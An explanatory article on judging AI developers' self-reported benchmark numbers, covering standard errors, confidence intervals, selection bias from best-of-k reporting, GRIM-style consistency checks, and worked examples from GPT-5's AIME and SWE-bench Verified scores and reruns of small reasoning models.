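# Signs of Small Samples and Cherry-Picking in AI Developers' Own Figures

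## What small samples and selection do to a published number

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes test results for it on the same day. The most prominent results appear in the launch post, the web page that announces the model, often in a table beside results for rival or earlier models (the comparators). A longer document, the system card, describes the model's capability and safety tests. Older or shorter versions are called model cards. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use these tests, and softer evidence such as staff surveys, to argue that a model is safe enough to use or sell. The numbers in these documents include scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with agreed answers), rates at which a model misbehaves or gives harmful help, and estimates of how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

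Most of these figures are self-reported, meaning the developer measured its own model and then decided what to publish. Unlike the reader, the developer's staff know how many questions a test had and how many runs (complete passes of the model through the test) they made. They also know which versions of the model they tried, with which prompts and tools, and which results they left out.

Developers also have a motive to select. Miller (2024), a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, describes a "highest number is best" mentality in the industry in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Developers print the top score in bold and do not necessarily test whether the lead could be due to chance. High scores attract money and attention. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a poor showing on an American defence agency's speech benchmark in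 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, and that a strong result on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* (2023) notes that organisers of machine learning competitions can also award a cash prize to a winner whose score does not differ significantly from those of the runners-up. For safety tests, developers usually have an incentive to report a low failure rate instead, because it makes a release easier to defend.

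But developers also have reasons to be accurate, since customers will use the model themselves and outsiders rerun many of the public tests. Selection can also be unintentional, as when an engineer reruns a test because the score looks suspiciously low but would have accepted a suspiciously high one.

### The standard error of a percentage

Suppose a model answers 45 of 50 questions correctly, a score of 90%. The 50 questions are a sample of all the questions the test's makers might have written, and another 50 of the same kind might well have produced 43 right answers, or 47. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured figure and the value that unlimited testing would give. For a percentage, with p the score written as a fraction and n the sample size (the number of independent observations behind the figure), it is

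SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which here comes to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 81.7% to 98.3%. A confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions, it contains the true value a stated share of the time.

With 450 right out of 500, the score is still 90%, but the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the usual interval narrows to between 87.4% and 92.6%. Ten times as many questions give only about three times the precision, because precision grows with the square root of the number of questions. Readers can't see this difference from the score alone. Reporting "90.0%" for the 50-question test is false precision, since one question moves the score by two points.

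The usual formula estimates the spread from the measured score as if it were the true one, a defect that matters for exactly the kind of test developers now favour. When a model does well by luck, the formula returns too small an error. At a perfect score, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width, and 50 right out of 50 appears to prove that the model never fails. Just short of a perfect score, the interval extends above 100%, as it does at 47, 48 and 49 right on a 50-question test.

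In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the usual confidence interval formula for small tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sample sizes, from 3 questions to 100. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and in smaller tests it did so less often. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the data many times, also fell short of 95%.

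They instead recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error for a sample of n is calculated from that true rate rather than from the score. For a score of 90% on 50 questions, the interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. At a true rate of 78.6%, the standard error is 5.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 11.4, the distance up to 90%. At 95.7%, the standard error is only 2.9 points, so 90% is about 1.96 standard errors below.

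| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 (90%) | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 450 of 500 (90%) | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| 49 of 50 (98%) | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 50 of 50 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

At 500 questions the choice of method hardly matters. Miller recommends the usual formula, and Bowyer and colleagues disagree with him less than the papers' titles suggest. They accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions, but decline to name an exact cut-off below which it breaks. They also argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. For a reader, whether a developer reports any interval at all matters much more than which method it used.

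Small tests are common because good questions are expensive to produce. Bowyer and colleagues cite a contract-reading benchmark of 510 documents whose expert labels cost an estimated $2 million. Other well-known tests are smaller. A paper of the mathematics contest AIME has 15 problems, and the machine learning benchmark MLE-bench has 75 competitions. Even a larger test yields small samples when a developer reports results by category. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

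### Related questions and paired comparisons

The formula for the standard error assumes that each question is drawn independently, which isn't true of many tests. A reading test may include a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss several of them. Those twelve answers therefore hold less information than answers to twelve unrelated questions.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same group, positive when the two scores fall on the same side of the average and negative when they fall on opposite sides. These terms cancel if the answers within a group are unrelated, while each group counts as a single observation if its answers always agree. In results from Anthropic's models, the correction made little difference on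 RACE-H, a school reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points. It rose from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

Squaring those ratios gives a rough estimate of how much information the tests contain. DROP's 9,622 questions carried about as much as 1,000 unrelated ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 700. A large published question count may therefore overstate the evidence, as may the count in a safety test made of many rewordings of a few scenarios. The correction for grouping needs a fair number of groups to work. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were also too narrow on small datasets, and only a Bayesian model of the grouping remained reliable.

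Asking a model each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the error that comes from the model's own randomness. It does not reduce the error that comes from using a limited set of questions, so 50 questions asked ten times each are not equivalent to 500 separate observations. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

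Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 87% on the same 500 questions, with standard errors of 1.34 and 1.50 points. If the two samples were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or 2.02 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's 3-point lead would then run from about −1 to +7 points, so chance could explain the lead.

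But the samples are not unrelated. Both models faced the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller's paired analysis looks at the difference question by question, so that shared difficulty drops out:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. If r is 0.5, the error falls to 1.43 points and the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8. The same two percentages now support a real, if barely established, lead. Miller's own illustration, with invented models, ends in a reversal: one model wins two of three benchmarks at first glance, and after pairing and clustering the only difference that stands is the one it lost.

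A reader who has only the two printed totals cannot do the paired calculation, which needs question-by-question results. The unpaired calculation is usually too cautious, so a lead that fails it may still be genuine. The developer has the question-by-question results and could report the paired comparison in one line. Miller asks developers to print the paired difference, its error and the correlation.

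Miller also calculates how many questions a test needs. To detect a gap of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, he gets 969, so he advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. He assumes two models whose question scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but he mistakenly writes 1/9. The correct figure gives about 730 questions. The result depends more on his assumption that the tester knows the model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If the model instead answers each question once and scores 0 or 1, the same formula gives about 3,600. Many benchmarks in launch tables have far fewer questions than any of these numbers, and leads of a point or two on them mean little without more detail.

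### When the count is zero

Safety tests often end in no failures at all, and there the usual formula gives an error of zero. A simple bound takes its place. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that chance at 5% and solve for p, and the answer is very nearly 3/n. So a developer who sees no failures in 50 trials can rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above about 6%. With 300 trials the bound is 1%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. (The Wilson interval for zero out of 50 reaches slightly higher, to 7.1%, because it divides its 5% allowance for error between the two ends. The 3/n rule puts all of it at one.)

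Medicine has long used this rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons for samples above 30, at a time when some surgeons were claiming operations with no deaths or even no complications. The rule doesn't account for how hard anyone looked for problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise drug trials, therefore recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long when a report finds zero harms. The same checks apply to tests of an AI model. If a thousand trials show no failures but the detector was weak, or the prompts would never have provoked the failure, the rule bounds the rate of detected failures on those prompts rather than the failure rate of interest.

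### The highest of several results

Everything so far concerns a single honest measurement. Selection adds an error of a different kind, one with a direction.

If two versions of a model are equally good, and a test is equally likely to score each of them one point too high or one point too low, at least one version will score too high in three of the four possible combinations. A developer who reports the higher score will therefore overstate the true score by a point three times in four and understate it by a point one time in four, an average overstatement of half a point. The bias comes from choosing the higher score, since each measurement is unbiased on its own.

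Best-of-k reporting means publishing the highest of k results. Suppose each result is the true value plus an independent random error that follows the bell curve, and let F(v) be the probability that a single result falls below v. The highest result falls below v only if all k results do, which has probability F(v)ᵏ. For ten results, this probability is one half where F(v) is 0.933, so the median of the highest result is 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The average of the highest result is the integral of v × k × F(v)ᵏ⁻¹ × f(v), where f is the bell curve for a single result. For k = 2, this average is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the true value.

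Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after the title of a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their values up to k = 10, and the last two rows below come from the same integral. The columns on the right show the bias for a model whose true score is 50%, where the standard error is 5 points on 100 questions and 1.6 points on 1,000.

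| Results to choose from (k) | Average excess, in standard deviations | Average best score, 100 questions | Average best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

The first few extra tries add most of the bias. Going from one result to ten adds 1.5 standard deviations, and going from ten to a hundred adds only one more. The bias is a multiple of the standard error, so it is larger when the sample is small. In the table, picking the best of ten runs inflates the score by nearly 8 points on the short test and by 2.4 on the long one.

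Error bars don't correct for selection. A 95% interval around a single, unselected result misses the true value one time in twenty. The miss rate rises to about half when the result is the best of 27 equally good candidates, because the highest score is on average two standard errors too high.

Correlated errors and real differences in quality both shrink the bias in practice. If the errors in the example with two versions always moved together, both scores would come out high or both low, and taking the better one would gain nothing. Models that take the same test share the luck of the questions, so selection can exploit only the smaller spread between runs. Under Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty, that spread is about 4.1 points on the 100-question test instead of 5, and the best of ten runs scores some 6 points above the model's average on those questions. For differences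 in quality, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates whose true values lie an equal distance apart. The excess is 0.85 standard deviations when there is no gap, 0.54 when the gap is one standard deviation, and 0.21 when it is two, because the highest scorer is then usually the best candidate and its rank depends less on luck. The table above is therefore close to a worst case, and applying it to a real launch gives something like an upper limit on the average bias.

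It is reasonable for a developer to test many variants and ship the one that scores best. But if the developer also publishes that score as an estimate of how good the model is, the estimate is biased by the selection. Testing only the chosen variant again, on new questions, removes the bias.

A developer can also select which benchmarks to report. Suppose it compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 unrelated benchmarks. By luck alone, the new model has about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant lead on at least one, and it will probably be ahead by some margin on about half. Selective reporting, the technical name for cherry-picking, means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. The developer would be doing this if it published only the benchmarks where its model was ahead, even though every number in its table would be correct.

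### Auditing numbers without the data

Readers of scientific papers, too, have long had to judge numbers without seeing the data. Over the past decade or so, a small group of researchers has developed methods for checking such numbers, and Heathers (2025) wrote the handbook, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*. According to its abstract, forensic metascience assesses the consistency of the numbers, images and text within a scientific statement. Its purpose is to adjust how far a reader trusts the work, and finding fraud is "simply the loudest consequence". The checks begin with whether percentages add up to 100, as Motulsky notes in *Book Review*, and go on to tools such as the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible for the stated sample size.

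A reader can learn a lot from published numbers alone. In the best-known case, *Statistical heartburn* (2017), van der Zee, Anaya and Brown examined four articles from Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, all apparently about the same lunches at one Italian buffet. They asked for the data, but the lab's communications specialist suggested that they repeat the study, so they worked from the printed articles. One table gave an average answer of 3.92 for ten people, which is impossible if the answers are whole numbers. The groups in the same table added up to 89 diners, but the study had 95. One article reported more people eating exactly two slices of pizza than another did, although the second apparently covered a larger sample from the same lunches. In all, they listed about 150 inconsistencies.

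An inconsistency means that two printed statements, or a printed statement and the auditor's assumptions, cannot both be true. It does not always mean that the publication is wrong, because the mistake may be the auditor's. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in which critics declared several averages impossible, and the researchers answered that each average combined two or three ratings per person. The critics had divided by the wrong number, and some of the averages were possible after all.

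An error is a number that is wrong, for whatever reason. Most have mundane causes. Smith and Winkler published a correction after a reader alerted them to a fault in their simulation, which had made the original figures for candidates of unequal quality wrong. They printed the original and corrected columns side by side, but Ben-Haim's lecture notes still used the wrong column twelve years later. Miller's 1/9 is another such error. These errors are also common. Van der Zee and colleagues cite studies of the published literature that put the prevalence of faulty p values, the usual measure of statistical significance, between 18% and almost 50%. One wrong number is therefore poor evidence of a wider problem, and although a large cluster in one place is better evidence, at first it is evidence only of carelessness.

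Whether an error is misconduct depends on what someone did, and often on what they intended, and a published paper rarely shows either. Outside auditors were right that something was badly wrong with the Wansink papers, but it took an investigation to establish what. Cornell's first review held that the errors "did not constitute scientific misconduct", according to a statement that Gelman (2017) reproduced on his statistics blog. The federal definition that Cornell relied on covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Gelman thought that so many wrong numbers, left uncorrected after others had pointed them out, met the definition of falsification whether the cause was fraud or "monumental sloppiness". A faculty committee later found that Wansink had falsified data, as WSKG's *Cornell Finds Laboratory Head Falsified Data* (2018) reported. In a statement carried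 by Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018), Wansink conceded wrong ages in two papers and some typos, but denied any intent.

Selective reporting doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it may not leave any inconsistency. A developer can publish only the best of ten runs, or leave out a denominator, without printing an impossible number. The federal definition covers some of this, since falsification includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the record misrepresents the research. But that rule is for publicly funded science, not for a company's launch post about its own product.

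## Working out the sample size from the printed digits

The average of 3.92 in the pizza studies was impossible because ten whole-number answers add up to a whole number, and a tenth of a whole number has at most one decimal place. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) makes this a general check that needs only a printed average and a sample size. The test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, multiplies the average by the sample size, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the sample size, and rounds to as many decimals as the original. If the result differs from the printed average, no set of whole-number answers could have produced that average. In the paper's worked example, the printed average rating from 52 people is 6.28. The product is 326.56, which rounds to 327, but 327/52 is 6.29. The next total down, 326, gives 6.27, so no whole-number total gives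 6.28.

The same procedure works for percentages. If a model gets k of N yes-or-no items right, its score must equal 100k/N after rounding. There are 1,000 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 99.9, so a test with fewer than about 1,000 items cannot produce all of them. Brown and Heathers ask, as an exercise, whether 29.1% of 847 people can agree with a statement. This is impossible, because 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

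The test is most powerful when N is small. On 30 questions, about 97% of one-decimal percentages are impossible, so a wrong number will almost always fail. On 500 questions, half are possible, and from about 1,000 upwards every number passes. For percentages without decimals, every number passes from only 100 questions. Testing several numbers together recovers some of the lost power. Brown and Heathers take an article with 75 participants and six mistyped averages, each with a 75% chance of passing, and calculate that all six would pass only 17.8% of the time.

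### From psychology papers to machine learning

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 articles published between 2011 and 2015 in three leading psychology journals, all containing the word "Likert", the name of a common rating scale. Only 71 had numbers that the test could check, and 36 of those contained at least one apparently impossible number. Brown and Heathers rated the problems as minor in 15 articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16.

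They then asked for the data behind the 21 worst cases. Nine research teams cooperated, and all nine had made at least one genuine reporting error. Most were ordinary mistakes: some researchers had printed a sample size that included people they later excluded, and one had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula. Two articles needed extensive corrections. The auditors had also misread an average of several ratings as a single rating. The other twelve teams refused, didn't reply, could not be reached or promised data that never came, so nobody knows whether their errors were also honest mistakes.

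*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended the method to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. Whole-number data allow only certain values of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and each value can occur only with certain averages. For example, five whole-number answers can have a variance of 0.16 only if their average ends in .2 or .8. A printed average and standard deviation must therefore each be possible, and they must also be possible together.

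GRIMMER is useful for AI results that come from ratings, such as experts' marks out of five. It adds little for right-or-wrong tests, where the percentage already determines the spread. On those tests, a printed standard error is more informative, because a reader can rearrange the usual formula to get n = p(1 − p)/SE². A score of 90% with a standard error of 4.2 points implies about 51 independent questions, close to the true 50 in the earlier example.

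*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) applies the same idea to programs that sort items into two classes, such as malignant and harmless. Researchers usually report several scores for such a program. Sensitivity is the share of positive items it catches, specificity is the share of negative items it correctly passes, and accuracy is the share of all items it gets right. All three come from the same counts, so they constrain one another. The consistency test searches for any set of whole-number counts that would give every printed score. In one of their examples, with 502 positive and 1,001 negative items, a sensitivity of 73.91% and a specificity of 87.41% are consistent with an accuracy of 82.90% but not 82.80%. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so readers can do a cruder check in their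 heads. One highly cited paper on skin lesions fails this check because it reported accuracies above both.

The method can also uncover a hidden choice of denominator. More than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina used the same test pictures, but some counted every pixel and others only those inside the circular field of view. The pixels outside it, about 30% of the total, are easy to classify, so counting them raises the accuracy. About 30% of the scores fitted neither way of counting. The rest fitted one or the other, so the papers' rankings of methods relied on scores that were not comparable.

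In another case, a paper on predicting premature birth reported an accuracy of 94.47% from 38 positive and 262 negative records. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of dividing those records for the test, and none fitted the printed scores. The scores did fit with 244 positives, the total after the researchers had added artificial ones, so they had probably tested their program on near-copies of its training data.

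Fazekas and Kovács released their tests as free software, *mlscorecheck* (2023), whose documentation also lists tests for problems with more than two classes and for numerical predictions. The package works best on several related scores from one experiment. AI launch tables usually print a single score per benchmark, so readers can normally apply only the simple GRIM arithmetic to them.

### GPT-5's 94.6% in mathematics

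Launch posts often omit the number of runs behind a score, even when the sample size is public. A reader can then use GRIM in reverse to find which numbers of runs fit the printed score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT‑5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools and 74.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published the same day, repeats both figures in a longer table. Neither post gives the number of runs.

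AIME 2025 consists of two papers of 15 problems, each with one right answer. A single run can therefore score 93.3% (28 right) or 96.7% (29 right), but nothing in between. If every run covers all 30 questions, the possible averages closest to 94.6% are:

| Runs | Answers in total | Nearest possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 93.3%, 96.7% |
| 2 | 60 | 93.3%, 95.0% |
| 3 | 90 | 94.4%, 95.6% |
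| 4 | 120 | 94.2%, 95.0% |
| 5 | 150 | 94.0%, 94.7% |
| 6 | 180 | 94.4%, 95.0% |
| 7 | 210 | 94.3%, 94.8% |
| 8 | 240 | 94.6% (227 right) |

Eight is the smallest number of runs that fits, but 13, 16 and any number above 33 also fit. The other scores in the same row suggest a larger number. GPT-5 mini's 91.1% cannot be an average of eight runs, because 218 right answers out of 240 make 90.8% and 219 make 91.3%. If OpenAI ran all seven models in the row equally often, the smallest number that fits every score is 27. But it may not have, since it could have taken the older models' scores from earlier tests.

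A single score that fits eight runs is weak evidence that there were eight, because about 24% of all one-decimal percentages fit. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released two days before GPT-5, lists twelve AIME scores without tools, for two models at three levels of reasoning effort on the 2024 and 2025 contests. All twelve fit eight runs, and some, such as 42.1%, fit no smaller number. Twelve percentages picked at random would all fit about once in 27 million tries, so OpenAI almost certainly averaged eight runs for those scores.

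Averaging over runs is good practice, but the extra digit it produces can mislead. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a change of one in the last digit of 94.6% represents about a thirtieth of a question. With enough runs, the decimal may be justified as a measure of how often GPT-5 solves these 30 problems, but it is too precise as a measure of the model's ability at contest mathematics. For a single run at about that score, the Wilson interval extends from roughly 80% to 99%. More runs would narrow it only to a limited extent, because there are still only 30 questions.

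Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) printed a similar comparison, with 94.0% on AIME for the new model and 94.6% for the old one. The gap is less than a fifth of one question, so it is no reason to think that GPT‑5.1 was worse at mathematics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* lists 100.0% for the next model. A perfect score is possible with any number of runs, so the number of runs can't be worked out from that figure.

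### GPT-5's 74.9% in coding

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. For each task, the model gets the code and a description of a problem, and its fix either passes the project's tests or fails. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single run over the full set always gives a score with an even digit after the decimal point and can't produce 74.9%.

OpenAI used only 477 of the tasks, but a single run over 477 tasks can't give 74.9% either, because solving 357 gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%. The figure must be an average over repeated attempts or the result of some other weighting. Two attempts per task would be enough, with 715 successes out of 954. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes averaging four tries per task for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, so OpenAI probably did something similar for GPT-5. The launch table gives o3 69.1%,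 which is also impossible in one run over 477 tasks. It gives o4-mini 68.1%, which is possible in one run (325 of 477), although that is a coincidence if both figures are four-try averages.

The 23 missing tasks matter more than the decimal place in the score. In the developers' post, OpenAI says both that the tasks' solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure" and that the tasks "could not run" there. If a task's reference solution fails on the tester's own computers, a model's correct fix might fail too, so there is a good case for leaving the task out. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the other 477 tasks, or about 357.3 on average. Counting all 23 missing tasks as failures would lower its score to about 71.5% of 500, and counting them all as successes would raise it to about 76.1%. That is a range of almost five points, while the standard error for a test of this size is about two.

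OpenAI did the pessimistic calculation itself for an earlier model, GPT‑4.1. Its April 2025 post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, says that the score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the omitted tasks count as zero. The GPT-5 posts don't include this calculation, but the post for developers names the 23 omitted tasks, and they are the same 23 as in April. OpenAI had therefore fixed the subset about four months before it launched GPT-5, so it probably did not pick the tasks to flatter that model's score.

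OpenAI's later results also suggest that the omission did not greatly inflate the launch score. In the GPT-5.1 post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 72.8% on all 500 tasks, about two points below the launch figure and within the range above. Some of the difference could come from chance or from a change in the harness, the software used to run the model in the test.

Other testers have dropped tasks for similar reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the group leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and notes that Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before moving to the full 500. To show that its own omission hardly matters, Epoch AI cites a public leaderboard on which GPT-5 mini would score 59.8% without the 16 tasks, against a reported 59.9% with all 500. If the leaderboard tested the model once, these figures can't be right, because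 no whole number of solved tasks gives 59.8% of 484 or 59.9% of 500. They work if swapped, since 290 of 484 is 59.9% and 299 of 500 is 59.8%. Epoch AI probably transposed them, which doesn't affect its conclusion.

OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports that it audited 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve and found remaining faults in the benchmark, which checking the printed digits could not have revealed.

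### When the arithmetic misleads

Every calculation above assumes ordinary rounding, but developers don't always round. If OpenAI had cut off the extra digits instead, 94.6% could be an average of just five AIME runs, since 142 correct answers out of 150 is 94.67%. The gpt-oss card suggests that this happens. Six of its twelve AIME scores with tools can't be averages of eight runs under ordinary rounding, but four of those six can be if the extra digits were cut off. The same count of 220 out of 240 may appear as both 91.7% (without tools) and 91.6% (with tools). The other two of the six, 86.0% and 96.0%, don't fit eight runs either way, and we can't tell why from the digits alone.

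Averages that fall exactly halfway between two printable values can also mislead. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, the July 2026 commentary on disputes over the test, discusses a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group and a printed average of 5.67. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which rounds up to 5.68, so the commentary counts 5.67 as a borderline failure. Brown and Heathers would have accepted it, because they allowed rounding in either direction. Dropping a final zero also creates ambiguity. For 16 people, an average of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not, and a reader who sees 3.4 can't always tell which one the writer meant.

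The commentary's most serious warning is about data that were never whole numbers. Critics have declared average ages impossible because they assumed researchers recorded age in completed years, when the ages may have included fractions. In those cases, failing the test is not evidence of an error. The same problem arises with AI tests that give partial credit. For example, OpenAI's long-context test scores each answer by how closely its text matches the correct one, so GPT-5's score of 95.2% could come from almost any number of questions.

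Weighted averages cause similar false alarms. OpenAI's figure for the image benchmark MMMU-Pro is the average of scores on two versions of the test, so it might wrongly look impossible when checked against the total number of questions. Excluding items also changes the denominator, as with the 477 tasks. In principle, a developer could also lose a few answers to crashes and divide by the number remaining, so even a single run of a well-known benchmark could give an odd-looking score.

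For these reasons, the commentary advises auditors to state their assumptions along with the result. For GPT-5, an auditor can defensibly claim only that 74.9% cannot come from one run over 477 tasks if each task is scored pass or fail and weighted equally. The launch posts therefore describe the test incompletely, and the obvious next step is to ask OpenAI how many times it ran the test. An impossible number is not evidence of dishonesty, and here OpenAI most likely averaged several attempts, which is better practice than reporting one.

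## One run, many runs or the best run: scores on short reasoning tests

The number of runs behind a score matters most on short tests, where the same model can score much higher or lower from one run to the next. Language models pick each word partly at random. A number called the seed determines the random picks, so changing only the seed gives a fresh run of the same model.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how much the random seed alone can change a score. They ran nine small, freely downloadable models 20 times each on three mathematics tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH500 (500). Scores varied between seeds by up to 13 points on AMC and up to 15 on AIME, where 15 points is four or five problems.

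They describe these differences as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper end can't be right. If a model answers each problem independently, its standard deviation on 30 fixed problems is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which occurs when it solves every problem half the time. The highest value for AIME 2024 in their results table is 8.9, and most are between 3 and 7. The 15 points are more likely the gap between a model's high and low runs. But even a standard deviation of 5 points is large, because it means that about a third of single runs miss the model's average by more than 5 points.

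Averaging several runs shrinks this error, from 5 points for one run to 3.5 for two and 1.6 for ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this short. More runs would shrink the error further, and the error on the difference between two models is still 2.2 points with ten runs each.

Developers differ in how many runs they use to calculate a score. In the paper's survey of test settings for 21 open models, DeepSeek's scores are averages of 64 runs, DeepScaleR's of 16, STILL-3's of five and LIMR's of four. Developers scored three models on a single run, with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random the word choice is, and at zero a model always picks its most probable next word, so a second run would have given nearly the same answers.

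Testers also choose the temperature, and moving it between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise testers to find the best temperature for each model and compare the models at those settings. This treats the models equally, but they tried eleven temperatures, and a tester who picks the best of eleven on the same 30 problems will publish a score that is somewhat too high. Hardware also affected scores. With the same settings, one model's AIME averages differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, and another's by up to 6.

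### Which gains survived a rerun

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested models whose developers had announced improvements, running each AIME and AMC test ten times and the longer tests three times. Many of these models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Other groups had trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The table gives the average scores of some of the re-tested models, with the standard deviation of single runs after the ± sign.

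| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. In the re-test, the models gained 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points on AIME 2024, all well within the range of chance. Of the models in this group, Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust.

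A reader can check that verdict from the table. Dividing each standard deviation by √10 gives the standard error of the average, and DeepScaleR's lead over the starting model is about 3.2 standard errors on the 2024 problems and 3.8 on the 2025 ones. But STILL-3's lead on the 2024 problems is 2.6 standard errors, which would normally count as significant, although the paper lists the model among those with no significant improvement. The better reason to doubt STILL-3 is that its lead shrank from 6.0 points on the 2024 problems to 1.7 on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, meaning that the training suited the old problems in particular. A developer who tries several versions and keeps the one with the best 2024 score would also see a drop on new problems, because any best-of-k score is inflated.

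They draw a stronger conclusion from their opening figure than the data support. All the reinforcement learning gains in the figure fall inside the range of the starting model's runs, and they take this to suggest that the new models aren't significantly better. But the figure compares averages with the scatter of single runs, which is much wider than the error of an average. DeepScaleR's 37.0% also falls inside that scatter, even though its gain is real. The figure does show that one lucky run of the starting model could match a new model's average, so a comparison of single runs would have been worthless here.

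Other gains were so large that even a single run would probably have revealed them. Several groups had trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from stronger models. The original model scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, while one such version, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% and the next, OpenThinker2, scored 53.0%. On AIME 2025, the three models scored 7.3%, 26.0% and 41.0%, respectively.

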